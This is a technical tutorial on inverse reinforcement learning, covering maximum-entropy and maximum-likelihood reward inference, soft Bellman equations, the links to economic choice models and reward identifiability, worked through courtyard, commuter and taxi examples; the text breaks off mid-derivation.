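# Maximum-likelihood and deep neural network reward functions in inverse reinforcement learning

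## Inferring a reward function from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of recovering a reward function from observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores each step, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour with the highest total score. The reward is easy to write for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw) but hard to write for driving. The programmer would have to list red lights, pedestrians and everything else a good driver pays attention to, and then, as Jordan Alexander remarks in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. IRL instead starts from recordings of people who already do the task and looks for a reward function that explains what they did.

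Google Maps is the largest published real-world use of inverse reinforcement learning known to Rawat and Rust (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Its developers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, to capture how travellers weigh traffic against distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on that reward function improved route quality by 16–24%.

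A simpler way to use recordings of an expert is to copy the expert's actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) calls this behaviour cloning. A model learns by supervised learning which action the expert takes in each state, without using a reward. Small errors add up and carry the agent into states that the expert never visited, where the model has no examples to copy. A reward can still score actions in those states. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced the field's first algorithms in 2000, called the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

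### States, actions and values

The standard setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ for reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s, a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

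For example, a delivery robot might have to cross a courtyard from a gate to a door. At the gate it can cut across one square of grass or go round over two squares of pavement. After that it has only one way to go, and the run ends at the door. The MDP has five states (gate, grass, two pavement squares, door), and every move succeeds, so all transition probabilities are 0 or 1. The robot earns −1 for entering a pavement square, −4 for entering the grass and 10 for reaching the door, with $\gamma = 0.9$.

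A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The value $V(s)$ of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from there on. The Q-value is the same quantity for a particular first action:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

The robot steps straight from the grass to the door and receives a reward of 10, so the Q-value of the grass route at the gate is −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5. The Q-value of the pavement route is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. An optimal policy takes the action with the highest Q-value in every state, so at the gate it takes the pavement route.

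A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as stepping from the gate to the pavement, along the pavement, and then to the door. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory of the person or agent whose reward function the observer wants to know.

### The inverse problem

Now hide the rewards and keep the rest. The observer knows the layout of the courtyard and sees that the robot goes round. What is its reward function? Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the question in this form, and began by describing every reward under which a given policy is optimal. For a finite MDP with one reward per state the test is a set of linear inequalities. Let $a_1$ stand for whatever action the observed policy takes, $P_a$ for the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$, and $R$ for the list of rewards. The policy is optimal exactly when, for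 every other action $a$,

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0.$$

The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ gives the value of each state under the observed policy. The first bracket compares where the observed action leads with where the alternative leads. The condition therefore means that in every state, no other action would lead to states with higher values on average.

If $R = 0$, the left side is zero for every policy, so every policy is optimal and the zero reward "explains" any behaviour. In a task that never ends, any constant reward does the same. Excluding the zero reward does not help much. With the other rewards in the courtyard held fixed, going round is optimal whenever the grass penalty is 2.8 or more, so a robot that always takes the pavement could have a grass penalty of 3, 4 or 4,000. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) credit Russell with recognising in 1998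 that the reward stays undetermined even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. Later proofs address which parts of it stay undetermined, and under which assumptions.

Ng and Russell added preferences to choose among the candidate rewards. They favoured the reward with the largest gap in value between the observed action and the next best one, capped the size of rewards, and penalised their total size, which drives most of them to zero. Both preferences fit into a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently. They described these as natural heuristics and acknowledged that others might work as well.

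### Parameters in place of a table

The list $R$ has one free number per state. This is harmless in the courtyard, but most state spaces are far larger. For example, two position coordinates, a heading and a speed, each divided into 100 steps, give 100 million states. Any set of demonstrations visits only a small fraction of them, and the number for an unvisited state can often take many values without affecting the fit.

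Ng and Russell's second algorithm, meant for state spaces that may be infinite, therefore replaces the table with a weighted sum of features:

$$r(s; \theta) = \theta_1 \phi_1(s) + \theta_2 \phi_2(s) + \dots + \theta_d \phi_d(s).$$

Someone chooses each feature $\phi_i$, a number computed from the state, and the algorithm learns only the weights $\theta$. The courtyard needs only three features, which indicate whether a square is pavement, grass or the door. The same three weights would work for a courtyard of ten thousand squares. Gammelli and colleagues give two advantages of using such parametric functions to approximate values, and both also apply to rewards. There are fewer numbers to learn than states, and what the algorithm learns from the demonstrations about one patch of grass also applies to patches the robot has never crossed.

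However, the form chosen for the reward function limits which rewards can be inferred. If the robot keeps to the shade but no feature measures shade, no choice of weights can express its reward, and the fit will attribute the effect of shade to whichever feature correlates with it.

### Feature matching and margins

Linear rewards have a convenient property. The value of a policy equals the weights times its expected feature counts, that is, the discounted number of times it meets each feature. For the two routes the counts are these:

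| Route | Pavement | Grass | Door | Value with weights −1, −4, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round by the pavement | 1.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 6.2 |
| Across the grass | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 5.0 |

Abbeel and Ng (2004) built on this in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A policy with the same feature counts as the expert's earns the same value under any set of reward weights, including the expert's unknown true weights. Their algorithm finds weights under which the expert outperforms all the learner's policies so far, trains a new policy on those weights, and repeats until the feature counts match. Matching the counts is enough to imitate the expert, but it doesn't determine the weights. Margin methods, the first of which was Ng and Russell's linear program, choose the weights under which the expert's behaviour outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin. Ratliff and colleagues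 (2006) refined this by requiring a larger margin over policies that differ more from the demonstration.

Requiring a wide margin also affects which reward is learned. If the weights are capped at 10 in size, the widest margin in the courtyard comes from +10 for pavement, −10 for grass and −10 for the door, which rewards the robot for lingering on the pavement and penalises it for reaching its destination. Adding a penalty on the size of the weights removes the odd value at the door, but that penalty is another of the designer's preferences, not evidence about the robot. Arora and Doshi write more generally in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that maximum-margin approaches introduce a bias into the learned reward. Rawat and Rust relay a second objection, from Brian Ziebart and colleagues, that margin methods treat the demonstration as clearly better than the alternatives,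 while real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes plainly suboptimal.

### Giving imperfect behaviour a probability

Suppose a robot takes the pavement in seven of ten recorded runs and crosses the grass in the other three. If the robot is exactly optimal, it can take both routes only if they have equal total reward, which implies a grass penalty of 2.8. A split of nine to one or one to nine would imply the same penalty. A model that assumes the robot makes no mistakes therefore cannot use the proportions, which are most of what the observer has learned.

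The usual repair is the Boltzmann-rational model, which makes every action possible and better actions more likely:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}.$$

The formula is also called the softmax. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, choices are completely random when the rationality parameter $\beta$ is zero and perfectly optimal when it is infinite. Between these extremes, the more reward a mistake loses, the less likely it is. In the courtyard, with the original rewards, the robot goes round half the time at $\beta = 0$, 77% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 99.8% of the time at $\beta = 5$.

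*LESS is More* (2020) traces the formula to mathematical psychology, where Duncan Luce's choice axiom makes the probability of an option proportional to its desirability. If desirability grows exponentially with reward and the options are whole trajectories, this gives the Boltzmann model that roboticists use. Economists derived the same formula from different assumptions. In the dynamic discrete choice models that Rawat and Rust compare with IRL, the agent always chooses optimally, but part of its reward is invisible to the observer and varies at random from one occasion to the next. If that hidden part follows an extreme value distribution, the observer sees softmax probabilities. The three grass runs could therefore be slips, as in the first account, or optimal choices made for a reason the observer couldn't see, such as a van blocking the pavement. Both accounts give the same choice probabilities,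 so we cannot tell from the recordings alone which is right.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) calls the Boltzmann model the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. It shows that this is the only model satisfying a set of axioms, one of which is that the relative preference between two actions does not depend on which other actions are available. That assumption is reasonable when the actions are distinct, but it fails when some are near-duplicates. Adding a second pavement route identical to the first lowers the predicted share of grass runs from 23% to 13% at $\beta = 1$, even though the grass route has not changed. Many trajectories are near-duplicates of one another, which is why *LESS is More* looks for a replacement for the Boltzmann model. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* goes further and argues that inferring human values accurately requires richer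 models of bounded rationality. Still, unlike the margin methods, the Boltzmann model gives the probability of the observed behaviour under any candidate reward.

### Likelihood, prior and posterior

Once we can compute the probability of behaviour under a given reward function, we can infer the reward using ordinary statistics. For example, suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability $p$, and ten tosses give seven heads. The likelihood of a value of $p$ is the probability it assigns to the observed tosses, $p^7(1-p)^3$. This is about 0.00098 for a fair coin ($p = 0.5$) and about 0.0022 for $p = 0.7$. The likelihood is highest at $p = 0.7$, so 0.7 is the maximum-likelihood estimate (MLE).

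A prior is a probability distribution that expresses a belief about the coin before it is tossed. For example, a belief as strong as if four heads and four tails had already been seen gives a prior proportional to $p^4(1-p)^4$. Multiplying the likelihood by the prior and rescaling so that the total is 1 gives the posterior, the distribution over $p$ after the tosses. The posterior's peak is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, here 11/18, or about 0.61. Under a flat prior, the MAP estimate equals the MLE.

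Both are point estimates, single values with no measure of how many other values fit about as well. The spread of the posterior provides that measure. The MLE is 0.7 after either seven heads in ten flips or 700 in 1,000, but the posterior's standard deviation is about 0.11 in the first case and about 0.014 in the second.

The courtyard example works like the coin, except that the probability depends on a reward. If $\beta = 1$ and all rewards except the grass penalty $g$ are fixed, the robot takes the pavement with probability $1/(1 + e^{-(g - 2.8)})$. If it does so in seven of ten runs, the MLE of $g$ is about 3.65. If it did so in all ten, the likelihood would keep rising with $g$ and there would be no finite MLE. A suitable prior prevents this. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), were the first to combine a prior over rewards with a softmax likelihood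 and compute a posterior. They also found that Ng and Russell's margin method amounts to a MAP estimate under a Laplacian prior, under which most rewards are likely to be near zero.

With more than a handful of weights, no simple formula gives the maximum, so algorithms search for it by following the gradient of the likelihood. The maximum also may not be unique. If all three courtyard weights can vary, a whole plane of them fits the seven-to-three record exactly as well as the best value of $g$ did. One point on that plane gives zero to both grass and pavement and −9.4 to the door, so the robot goes round only to arrive later. An algorithm that returns a single most likely reward could return that one, and a robot trained on it would never deliver anything if it were then allowed to stand still.

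How useful is the single most likely reward when other rewards fit the data about as well but lead to different behaviour in situations the data doesn't cover? And what changes when the reward is a neural network with millions of parameters that takes camera images, sensor maps or text directly as input, rather than three weights on features that a person chose?

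## The likelihood of demonstrations and how it is maximised

To find the reward under which the demonstrations are most probable, we need a formula for their probability. Two are in common use. One applies the softmax to whole trajectories, and the other applies it to each action separately. They give the same answer in the courtyard, where the robot makes a single choice, but can differ when one choice leads to another.

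### Probabilities for whole trajectories

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the trajectory form. When every action has a certain outcome, the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ is

$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(R(\tau;\theta))}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau'} \exp(R(\tau';\theta)).$$

Here $R(\tau;\theta)$ is the total reward along the trajectory. The normaliser $Z$ sums over every trajectory the agent could have taken, so the probabilities add up to 1. Two trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by about 2.7. The formula needs no separate rationality parameter $\beta$, because doubling all the weights has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

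If the $N$ demonstrations are independent, their likelihood is the product of their probabilities. It is easier to work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} R(\tau_i;\theta) - N \log Z(\theta).$$

Raising the reward of the demonstrated trajectories increases the first term, but raising the reward of any trajectory increases $Z$. A reward function therefore fits the demonstrations well only if it assigns them higher reward than the alternatives.

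For example, suppose a commuter has three routes to work. Route A has a toll, route B has a ferry, and route C has both. In ten trips the commuter takes A six times, B three times and C once. The reward function has one weight for tolls, $\theta_T$, and one for ferries, $\theta_F$, so the total rewards of the three routes are $\theta_T$, $\theta_F$ and $\theta_T + \theta_F$. If both weights are zero, each route has probability 1/3 and the log-likelihood is $10 \ln(1/3) = -10.99$.

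To improve on this, we need the gradient. With a linear reward, $R(\tau;\theta) = \theta \cdot \phi(\tau)$, where $\phi(\tau)$ adds up the features along the trajectory. The derivative of $\log Z$ is the average of $\phi(\tau)$ under the model's own probabilities, so

$$\nabla \ell(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi(\tau_i) - N \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid \theta)\, \phi(\tau).$$

The gradient is the observed feature counts minus the expected ones. The ten trips include seven tolls and four ferries. At zero weights, the expected count of each is 6.67, so the gradient is (0.33, −2.67). The table shows the results after one step of size 0.1 along this gradient and at the maximum.

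| Toll weight | Ferry weight | Expected tolls | Expected ferries | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.67 | 6.67 | −10.99 |
| 0.03 | −0.27 | 7.05 | 6.01 | −10.36 |
| −1.10 | −1.79 | 7 | 4 | −8.98 |

The toll weight first rises and then falls. Lowering the ferry weight shifts predicted trips towards route A, which has a toll, so after one step the model predicts more tolls than the commuter paid. At the maximum, the weights are $-\ln 3$ and $-\ln 6$, and the model gives the three routes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which exactly match the observed shares.

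The second derivative of the log-likelihood is minus $N$ times the covariance of the feature counts, so the log-likelihood is concave, although it can be flat in some directions. Gradient ascent therefore cannot get stuck on a lower peak. At the maximum, the observed and expected feature counts are equal, which is the matching condition from Abbeel and Ng.

With few demonstrations, the observed counts are uncertain. Ziebart and colleagues point out that if we only require the counts to match within a margin, the problem becomes a MAP estimate with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. The optimiser in their experiments shrank the weights in a similar way, so their published weights are not strictly maximum-likelihood estimates.

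### Where the entropy comes in

The name "maximum entropy" comes from a different derivation of the same formula, which starts by requiring only that the expected feature counts match the observed ones. Many distributions over trajectories usually meet this requirement. The principle of maximum entropy, due to the physicist E. T. Jaynes, selects the most spread-out of them, meaning the one with the highest entropy $-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau)$. Any other choice would favour some trajectories without justification from the feature counts.

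Solving this constrained problem gives the exponential formula above. Each constraint has a Lagrange multiplier, a number that measures how strongly the constraint binds, and these multipliers are the reward weights. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) uses this to derive a procedure that alternates between finding the best policy for the current weights and moving the weights in proportion to the mismatch in counts. This procedure is gradient ascent on the likelihood.

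With the commuter's three routes, the toll and ferry counts alone determine the probabilities, so maximising entropy has no effect. Suppose there is also a route D, a back road with neither toll nor ferry, which the commuter never takes. Many distributions, including the true one, now give seven tolls and four ferries per ten trips. The maximum-entropy distribution treats tolls and ferries as independent and gives A 42%, B 12%, C 28% and D 18%.

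The fitted toll weight is now +0.85 instead of −1.10. The commuter pays a toll on seven trips in ten, but only half of the available routes have one, so tolls look attractive. The model has no feature for the back road's drawbacks, such as its length. The inferred reward therefore depends on which alternatives the normaliser includes, as well as on what the demonstrator did.

### Computing the gradient without listing every path

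We could list the commuter's routes, but the number of routes grows exponentially with their length. Fifty junctions with two exits each give more than $10^{15}$ routes. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by using a backward pass to compute action probabilities and a forward pass to compute the expected number of visits to each state under the model.

Suppose that routes B and C both begin on a harbour road and split at the harbour. The commuter first chooses between A and the harbour road, and then, at the harbour, between B and C. The backward pass starts at the destination, with value zero, and works towards the start:

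$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp(Q(s,a)).$$

Soft value iteration sets $V(s)$ to the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the Q-values, whereas ordinary value iteration uses the largest Q-value. It is called soft because the logarithm is always somewhat higher than the largest Q-value and increases with every additional good action. The probability of an action is $\pi(a \mid s) = \exp(Q(s,a) - V(s))$.

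With the fitted weights, the Q-values at the harbour are −1.79 for B and −2.89 for C, which gives the harbour a soft value of −1.50. At the start, A has a Q-value of −1.10 and the harbour road has −1.50. The commuter therefore takes A with probability 60%, and if they take the harbour road instead, they then choose B with probability 75%.

The forward pass starts with all the probability at the first state and spreads it through the network one step at a time:

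$$D_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s}\sum_a D_t(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,p(s' \mid s,a).$$

Summing $D_t(s)$ over all steps gives the expected visitation counts. For ten trips under the model, these are four visits to the harbour, followed by B three times and C once. Multiplying these counts by the features gives seven tolls and four ferries, which are the expected feature counts in the gradient.

Both passes must run again after every change to the weights. Their computation time grows with the number of states, actions and steps, so a road network with hundreds of thousands of segments is manageable. If the reward is not linear, its derivative with respect to $\theta$ replaces the features, and backpropagation computes that derivative for a neural network. If there are too many states to sweep through, sampled trajectories can approximate the exact sum.

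### Probabilities for single actions

The action form multiplies the softmax probabilities of the individual actions in the record:

$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t}), \qquad \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \propto \exp(\beta\, Q_\theta(s,a)).$$

In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) used gradient ascent to maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations and named the method Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning (MLIRL). They considered it simple and natural but had not seen anyone describe it explicitly.

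The formula does not specify how $Q_\theta$ values later actions. If we use the soft value from the backward pass with $\beta = 1$, each term $\log \pi$ equals $r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)$. When we sum these terms along a trajectory, the intermediate values cancel, leaving $R(\tau) - V(s_0)$. Since $V(s_0) = \log Z$, this is the trajectory form. The equality breaks if we value states differently. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method, for example, values a state by its best action, and MLIRL uses the average of the Q-values, weighted by the probability of each action.

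All three versions can reproduce the commuter's ten trips exactly, with the same log-likelihood of −8.98, but they infer different rewards:

| How the harbour is valued ($\beta = 1$) | Toll weight | Ferry weight |
|---|---|---|
| Soft value (maximum entropy) | −1.10 | −1.79 |
| Best action (Ramachandran and Amir) | −1.10 | −1.50 |
| Average over actions (MLIRL) | −1.10 | −1.23 |

Under the soft value, the harbour road is worth more because it offers two routes, so a heavier ferry penalty is needed to explain why the commuter uses that road only four times in ten. The average lowers the road's value to account for the trips on which the commuter picks the worse route. These differences come entirely from assumptions about how the commuter looks ahead.

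Ziebart and colleagues object to valuing states by the best action because this causes label bias. If routes A, B and C are equally good, and B and C share a first step, the trajectory form gives each route a probability of 1/3. The action form gives A 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each, because B and C split the probability of their shared step. Under the action form, the route with the highest reward may therefore not be the most probable.

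This is a fault if the commuter compares complete routes, but if B and C are almost the same road, 50–25–25 may be the better prediction. *LESS is More* criticises the Boltzmann model for how it handles near-duplicates, and this problem applies to the trajectory form because it counts every variant of a route as a separate option. Neither likelihood is right for all demonstrators, but the trajectory form is easier to optimise because the action-based alternatives can have several local optima.

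The gradient of the action form also compares feature counts, but one decision at a time:

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\partial \theta} = \beta\left(\frac{\partial Q_\theta(s,a)}{\partial \theta} - \sum_b \pi_\theta(b \mid s)\frac{\partial Q_\theta(s,b)}{\partial \theta}\right).$$

When $Q$ is defined for optimal behaviour after the first action, $\partial Q / \partial \theta$ is the list of feature counts that the agent can expect after that action. This derivative is difficult to compute because changing the weights also changes the optimal policy. In *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012) tried treating the policy as fixed for small changes in the weights. On a grid world and a sailing simulator, this approximation ran considerably faster with practically no loss of quality. Maximum likelihood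 always gave better results than the two other methods they compared it with, policy matching and a multiplicative-weights algorithm.

### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the trajectory form on GPS traces they collected from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as a deterministic MDP with over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 900,000 actions, one for each possible move at a junction. They assumed that the weights are the same for every destination, so they could fit one reward to trips to different places.

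The traces gave about 13,000 trips. The researchers discarded roughly 30% as too short, too noisy or too circular, trained on a fifth of the rest, and kept 7,403 trips for testing. The reward had 22 features describing road type, speed, number of lanes and the turns between segments. Each model had to predict the route of each test trip from its start and end.

| Model | Share of route distance predicted | Trips with at least 90% of distance predicted | Average log-probability |
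|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action form, most probable path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action form, cheapest path | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy was significantly better on every measure, but it predicted routes only one or two percentage points better than the action form. Choosing the fastest route got 72% of the distance right. The gap in log-probability is more impressive, because it means the maximum-entropy model gave the drivers' actual paths nearly three times the probability that the action form did, as a geometric mean. This matters when the goal is to predict how likely each route is, not only which is most likely.

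To save time and reduce cycles, the researchers normalised over a smaller set of reasonably good paths instead of all possible ones, which probably affected the weights. As the example of the commuter's back road shows, changing the set of alternatives can change a weight considerably and even reverse its sign. The test measures how well the reward predicts routes, not whether the weights match the drivers' actual preferences.

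The probabilities can also be used to infer where a driver is going. If a driver starts out heading west, Bayes' theorem lowers the probability of a destination to the east, because a trip there is unlikely to begin that way. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), a companion paper by the same group, used taxi data to predict the next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination of a partly completed trip.

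### Grid worlds and imitated drivers

The first demonstration of MLIRL used a single path across a 5×5 grid with puddles. The path was one of many shortest routes to the goal, and it missed the puddles. MLIRL gave the goal the highest reward and the puddles a lower reward than dry ground. Under these rewards, the path had a probability of 0.1662. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues take this to mean that the traveller avoided the puddles on purpose. That is the most likely explanation within the model, but a traveller who missed the puddles by luck could have taken the same path.

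The main comparison of MLIRL with other algorithms used a 16×16 grid divided into 16 square regions, each with its own unknown reward. Every move had a 30% chance of going in a random direction. The researchers generated demonstrations of up to 60 steps from the optimal policy and gave them to seven algorithms, averaging the results over five repetitions. With 30 or more demonstrations, MLIRL's policy earned more reward than those of the other six, which included maximum entropy, Abbeel and Ng's projection method and two linear programs.

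Maximum entropy did worse, apparently reversing the taxi result. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues suggest that it needs longer demonstrations, and it improved when they provided longer ones in a later experiment. The random moves may also have worsened its results, because the 2008 method handles them only approximately.

The same likelihood can be used to separate demonstrators who want different things. The researchers used expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating how likely each trajectory is to belong to each group and refitting each group's reward with MLIRL. They tried it on 12 trajectories through the puddle grid, five from an expert who avoided puddles and seven from one who ignored them. Although they allowed five groups, the algorithm found only two distinct policies and copies of them. Where trajectories could have come from either expert, it split them between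 the two policies.

They then used a simulated highway, where a person imitated four driving styles that differed in whether the driver avoided collisions and whether the driver avoided leaving the road. When the task was to drive like one of the four, MLIRL and maximum entropy performed best of the seven algorithms. Fitting a single reward to all the drivers did worse than separating them. In her doctoral thesis, *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2014), Vroman later applied the same likelihood to rewards that combine features non-linearly.

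### Random outcomes and the appearance of risk-seeking

Taxi drivers who turn left end up on the road to the left. In many other tasks, the same action can have several outcomes. Ziebart and colleagues extended the trajectory form to such cases by multiplying by the transition probabilities:

$$P(\tau \mid \theta) \approx \frac{\exp(R(\tau;\theta))}{Z(\theta)} \prod_t p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

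The formula was presented as an approximation that assumes the randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. When that assumption is false, the formula accounts for risk incorrectly.

For example, suppose a driver can cross a river by a bridge, which always costs 2, or by a tunnel, which costs nothing on half the days and 4 on the others. Both cost 2 on average, so a driver who cares only about average cost should be indifferent. But the formula averages the exponentials of the rewards. The bridge gets a weight of $e^{-2} = 0.135$ and the tunnel gets $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{0} + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-4} = 0.509$, so the model predicts that the driver takes the tunnel 79% of the time.

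The exponential wrongly raises the probability of lucky trajectories, as if the driver could control chance. In the model, 98% of tunnel trips are free of charge, although the tunnel is free on only half of all days.

This distorts the inferred reward. Suppose the driver uses each crossing half the time. To lower the predicted share of tunnel trips from 79% to 50%, the fit has to add a penalty of 1.33 to the tunnel that is not part of the driver's true reward. A planner that maximised the learned reward would then always take the bridge.

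Gleave and Toyer explain the bias in terms of entropy. The entropy of a trajectory is the sum of the entropy from the agent's choices and the entropy from the environment's randomness. Maximising the total therefore favours actions with unpredictable results. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the environment's part "bonus entropy" and notes that it can produce policies that head for the most random areas.

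Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, removed this part. They maximise only the causal entropy, which measures how unpredictable each action is given what the agent knows when it acts:

$$H(A \,\|\, S) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

The driver does not know whether the tunnel will be free until after choosing it, so the outcome must not influence the choice. Maximising causal entropy under the same feature-matching constraint gives the following recursion, here with a discount factor:

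$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_a \exp(Q(s,a)).$$

This is the soft Bellman equation. The agent controls only its actions, so the equation takes a soft maximum over actions and an ordinary average over outcomes. Both crossings now have a Q-value of −2, so the model predicts an even split between them. If no transition is random, the result is the same as in the 2008 method. The original derivation covered tasks of finite length, and Bloem and Bambos extended it to tasks of unlimited length in 2014, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016).

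The gradient is still the observed minus the expected feature counts. But a driver might have a run of bad luck in the tunnel, which would change the observed counts for reasons unrelated to the driver's preferences. The observed counts should therefore combine the driver's choices with the known transition probabilities rather than with the outcomes that occurred.

Ziebart and colleagues also prove that the causal model has the smallest worst-case error, measured by log-loss, of all ways of predicting the actions from the known feature counts. They tested the model on a simulated helicopter with random disturbances. By adding noise to an optimal controller, they generated five imperfect demonstrations of hovering, each 100 steps long. Maximum-margin planning performed poorly because no cost function makes the noisy flights optimal. The controller that was optimal for the causal-entropy cost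 function did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true costs, and often better. The guarantee that it does at least as well depends on the costs being quadratic in the state and action, as they were in this simulation.

### The same equation in economics

Economists had reached the soft Bellman equation more than twenty years earlier. Rawat and Rust trace it to 1987, when John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's model of one-off choices to sequences of choices. In Rust's model, each action has a preference shock $\varepsilon(a)$, which is the part of the reward that the observer cannot see.

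Three assumptions make the model tractable. The shocks add to the reward, they carry no information about later shocks or transitions beyond what the observed state already provides, and they follow an extreme value distribution with mean zero and scale $\sigma$. The expected value of the best option then has a simple formula:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \big(Q(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)\big)\right] = \sigma \log \sum_a \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\sigma}\right).$$

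With $\sigma = 1$ this is the value in the soft Bellman equation, and the choice probabilities are the same softmax. A linear reward therefore has the same action likelihood and the same maximum in both fields. Rust's estimation method, the nested fixed point algorithm, also has a familiar structure, in which an outer loop searches for better parameters and an inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation for each candidate.

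In practice, economists often include the transition probabilities in the likelihood and estimate them too. They have also looked for ways to avoid repeating the inner loop. In 1993, Hotz and Miller estimated the choice probabilities directly from the data and used them to compute the future values once, at the start. Rawat and Rust note that this saves much computation when the reward is linear, but noise in the first estimates makes the final ones less precise. In 2002, Aguirregabiria and Mira showed that updating the choice probabilities and re-estimating can recover the lost precision if the iterations converge.

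The two fields also interpret the entropy term differently. In the economic model, the average shock that the agent receives when choosing action $a$ is $-\sigma \log \pi(a \mid s)$, which is larger for less likely actions because an agent takes an unattractive option only when something unobserved strongly favours it. Averaged over all actions, this equals $\sigma$ times the entropy of the policy, so the entropy bonus is a real benefit that the observer cannot see. In much of the IRL literature, the term represents a direct preference for randomness, though Rawat and Rust doubt that people have any reason to care about randomness. The term can also model mistakes.

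It matters which interpretation is right when someone acts on the inferred reward. At the harbour, the commuter takes B three times in four and C otherwise. Suppose a navigation app stops offering C. If the trips on C were mistakes, the commuter's average reward from the harbour onwards improves from −2.07 to −1.79. If the commuter had good reasons for taking C, such as a friend to drop off, the average falls from −1.50 to −1.79.

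## What the likelihood cannot determine

Suppose the commuter's employer charges the same amount for parking on every route. If we add parking to the features, its weight $\theta_P$ changes the total reward of all three routes by the same amount and cancels out of every probability. The log-likelihood of the ten trips is −8.98 whether $\theta_P$ is −3, 0 or 3. The observed and expected parking counts are both ten, so the gradient with respect to $\theta_P$ is zero and gradient ascent leaves the weight at its initial value. More trips on these routes would not determine the weight either. But if a train opens with no toll, ferry or parking charge, the model predicts that the commuter takes it on 97% of days with $\theta_P = -3$ and on 8% of days with $\theta_P = 3$.

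A different problem arises if all ten trips take route A. As with the robot that takes the pavement on all ten runs, there is then no finite maximum. The log-likelihood is

$$\ell = -10 \log\left(1 + e^{\theta_F} + e^{\theta_F - \theta_T}\right).$$

With a toll weight of zero, the log-likelihood is −0.13 for a ferry weight of −5 and −0.0009 for a ferry weight of −10. The trips suggest that the commuter prefers a toll to a ferry, but not by how much. Even ten thousand trips would not determine this if the commuter never takes another route. A prior would stop the estimated ferry weight from falling without limit, but the estimate would then depend heavily on the prior. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the general reason: a policy that always takes the best action shows which action has the highest value, but not how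 much lower the other values are.

A softmax demonstrator's choices do show how much worse the other actions are, because it takes every action with some probability. Even then, the parking problem remains, and it is just one of many ways the reward can change without changing the likelihood.

### Many rewards for one policy

Suppose we have watched the commuter for so long that we know the probability of every action exactly. In the soft model with scale $\sigma$, the logarithm of an action's probability measures its advantage over the state's value:

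$$\sigma \log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

Substituting $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ and solving for the reward gives

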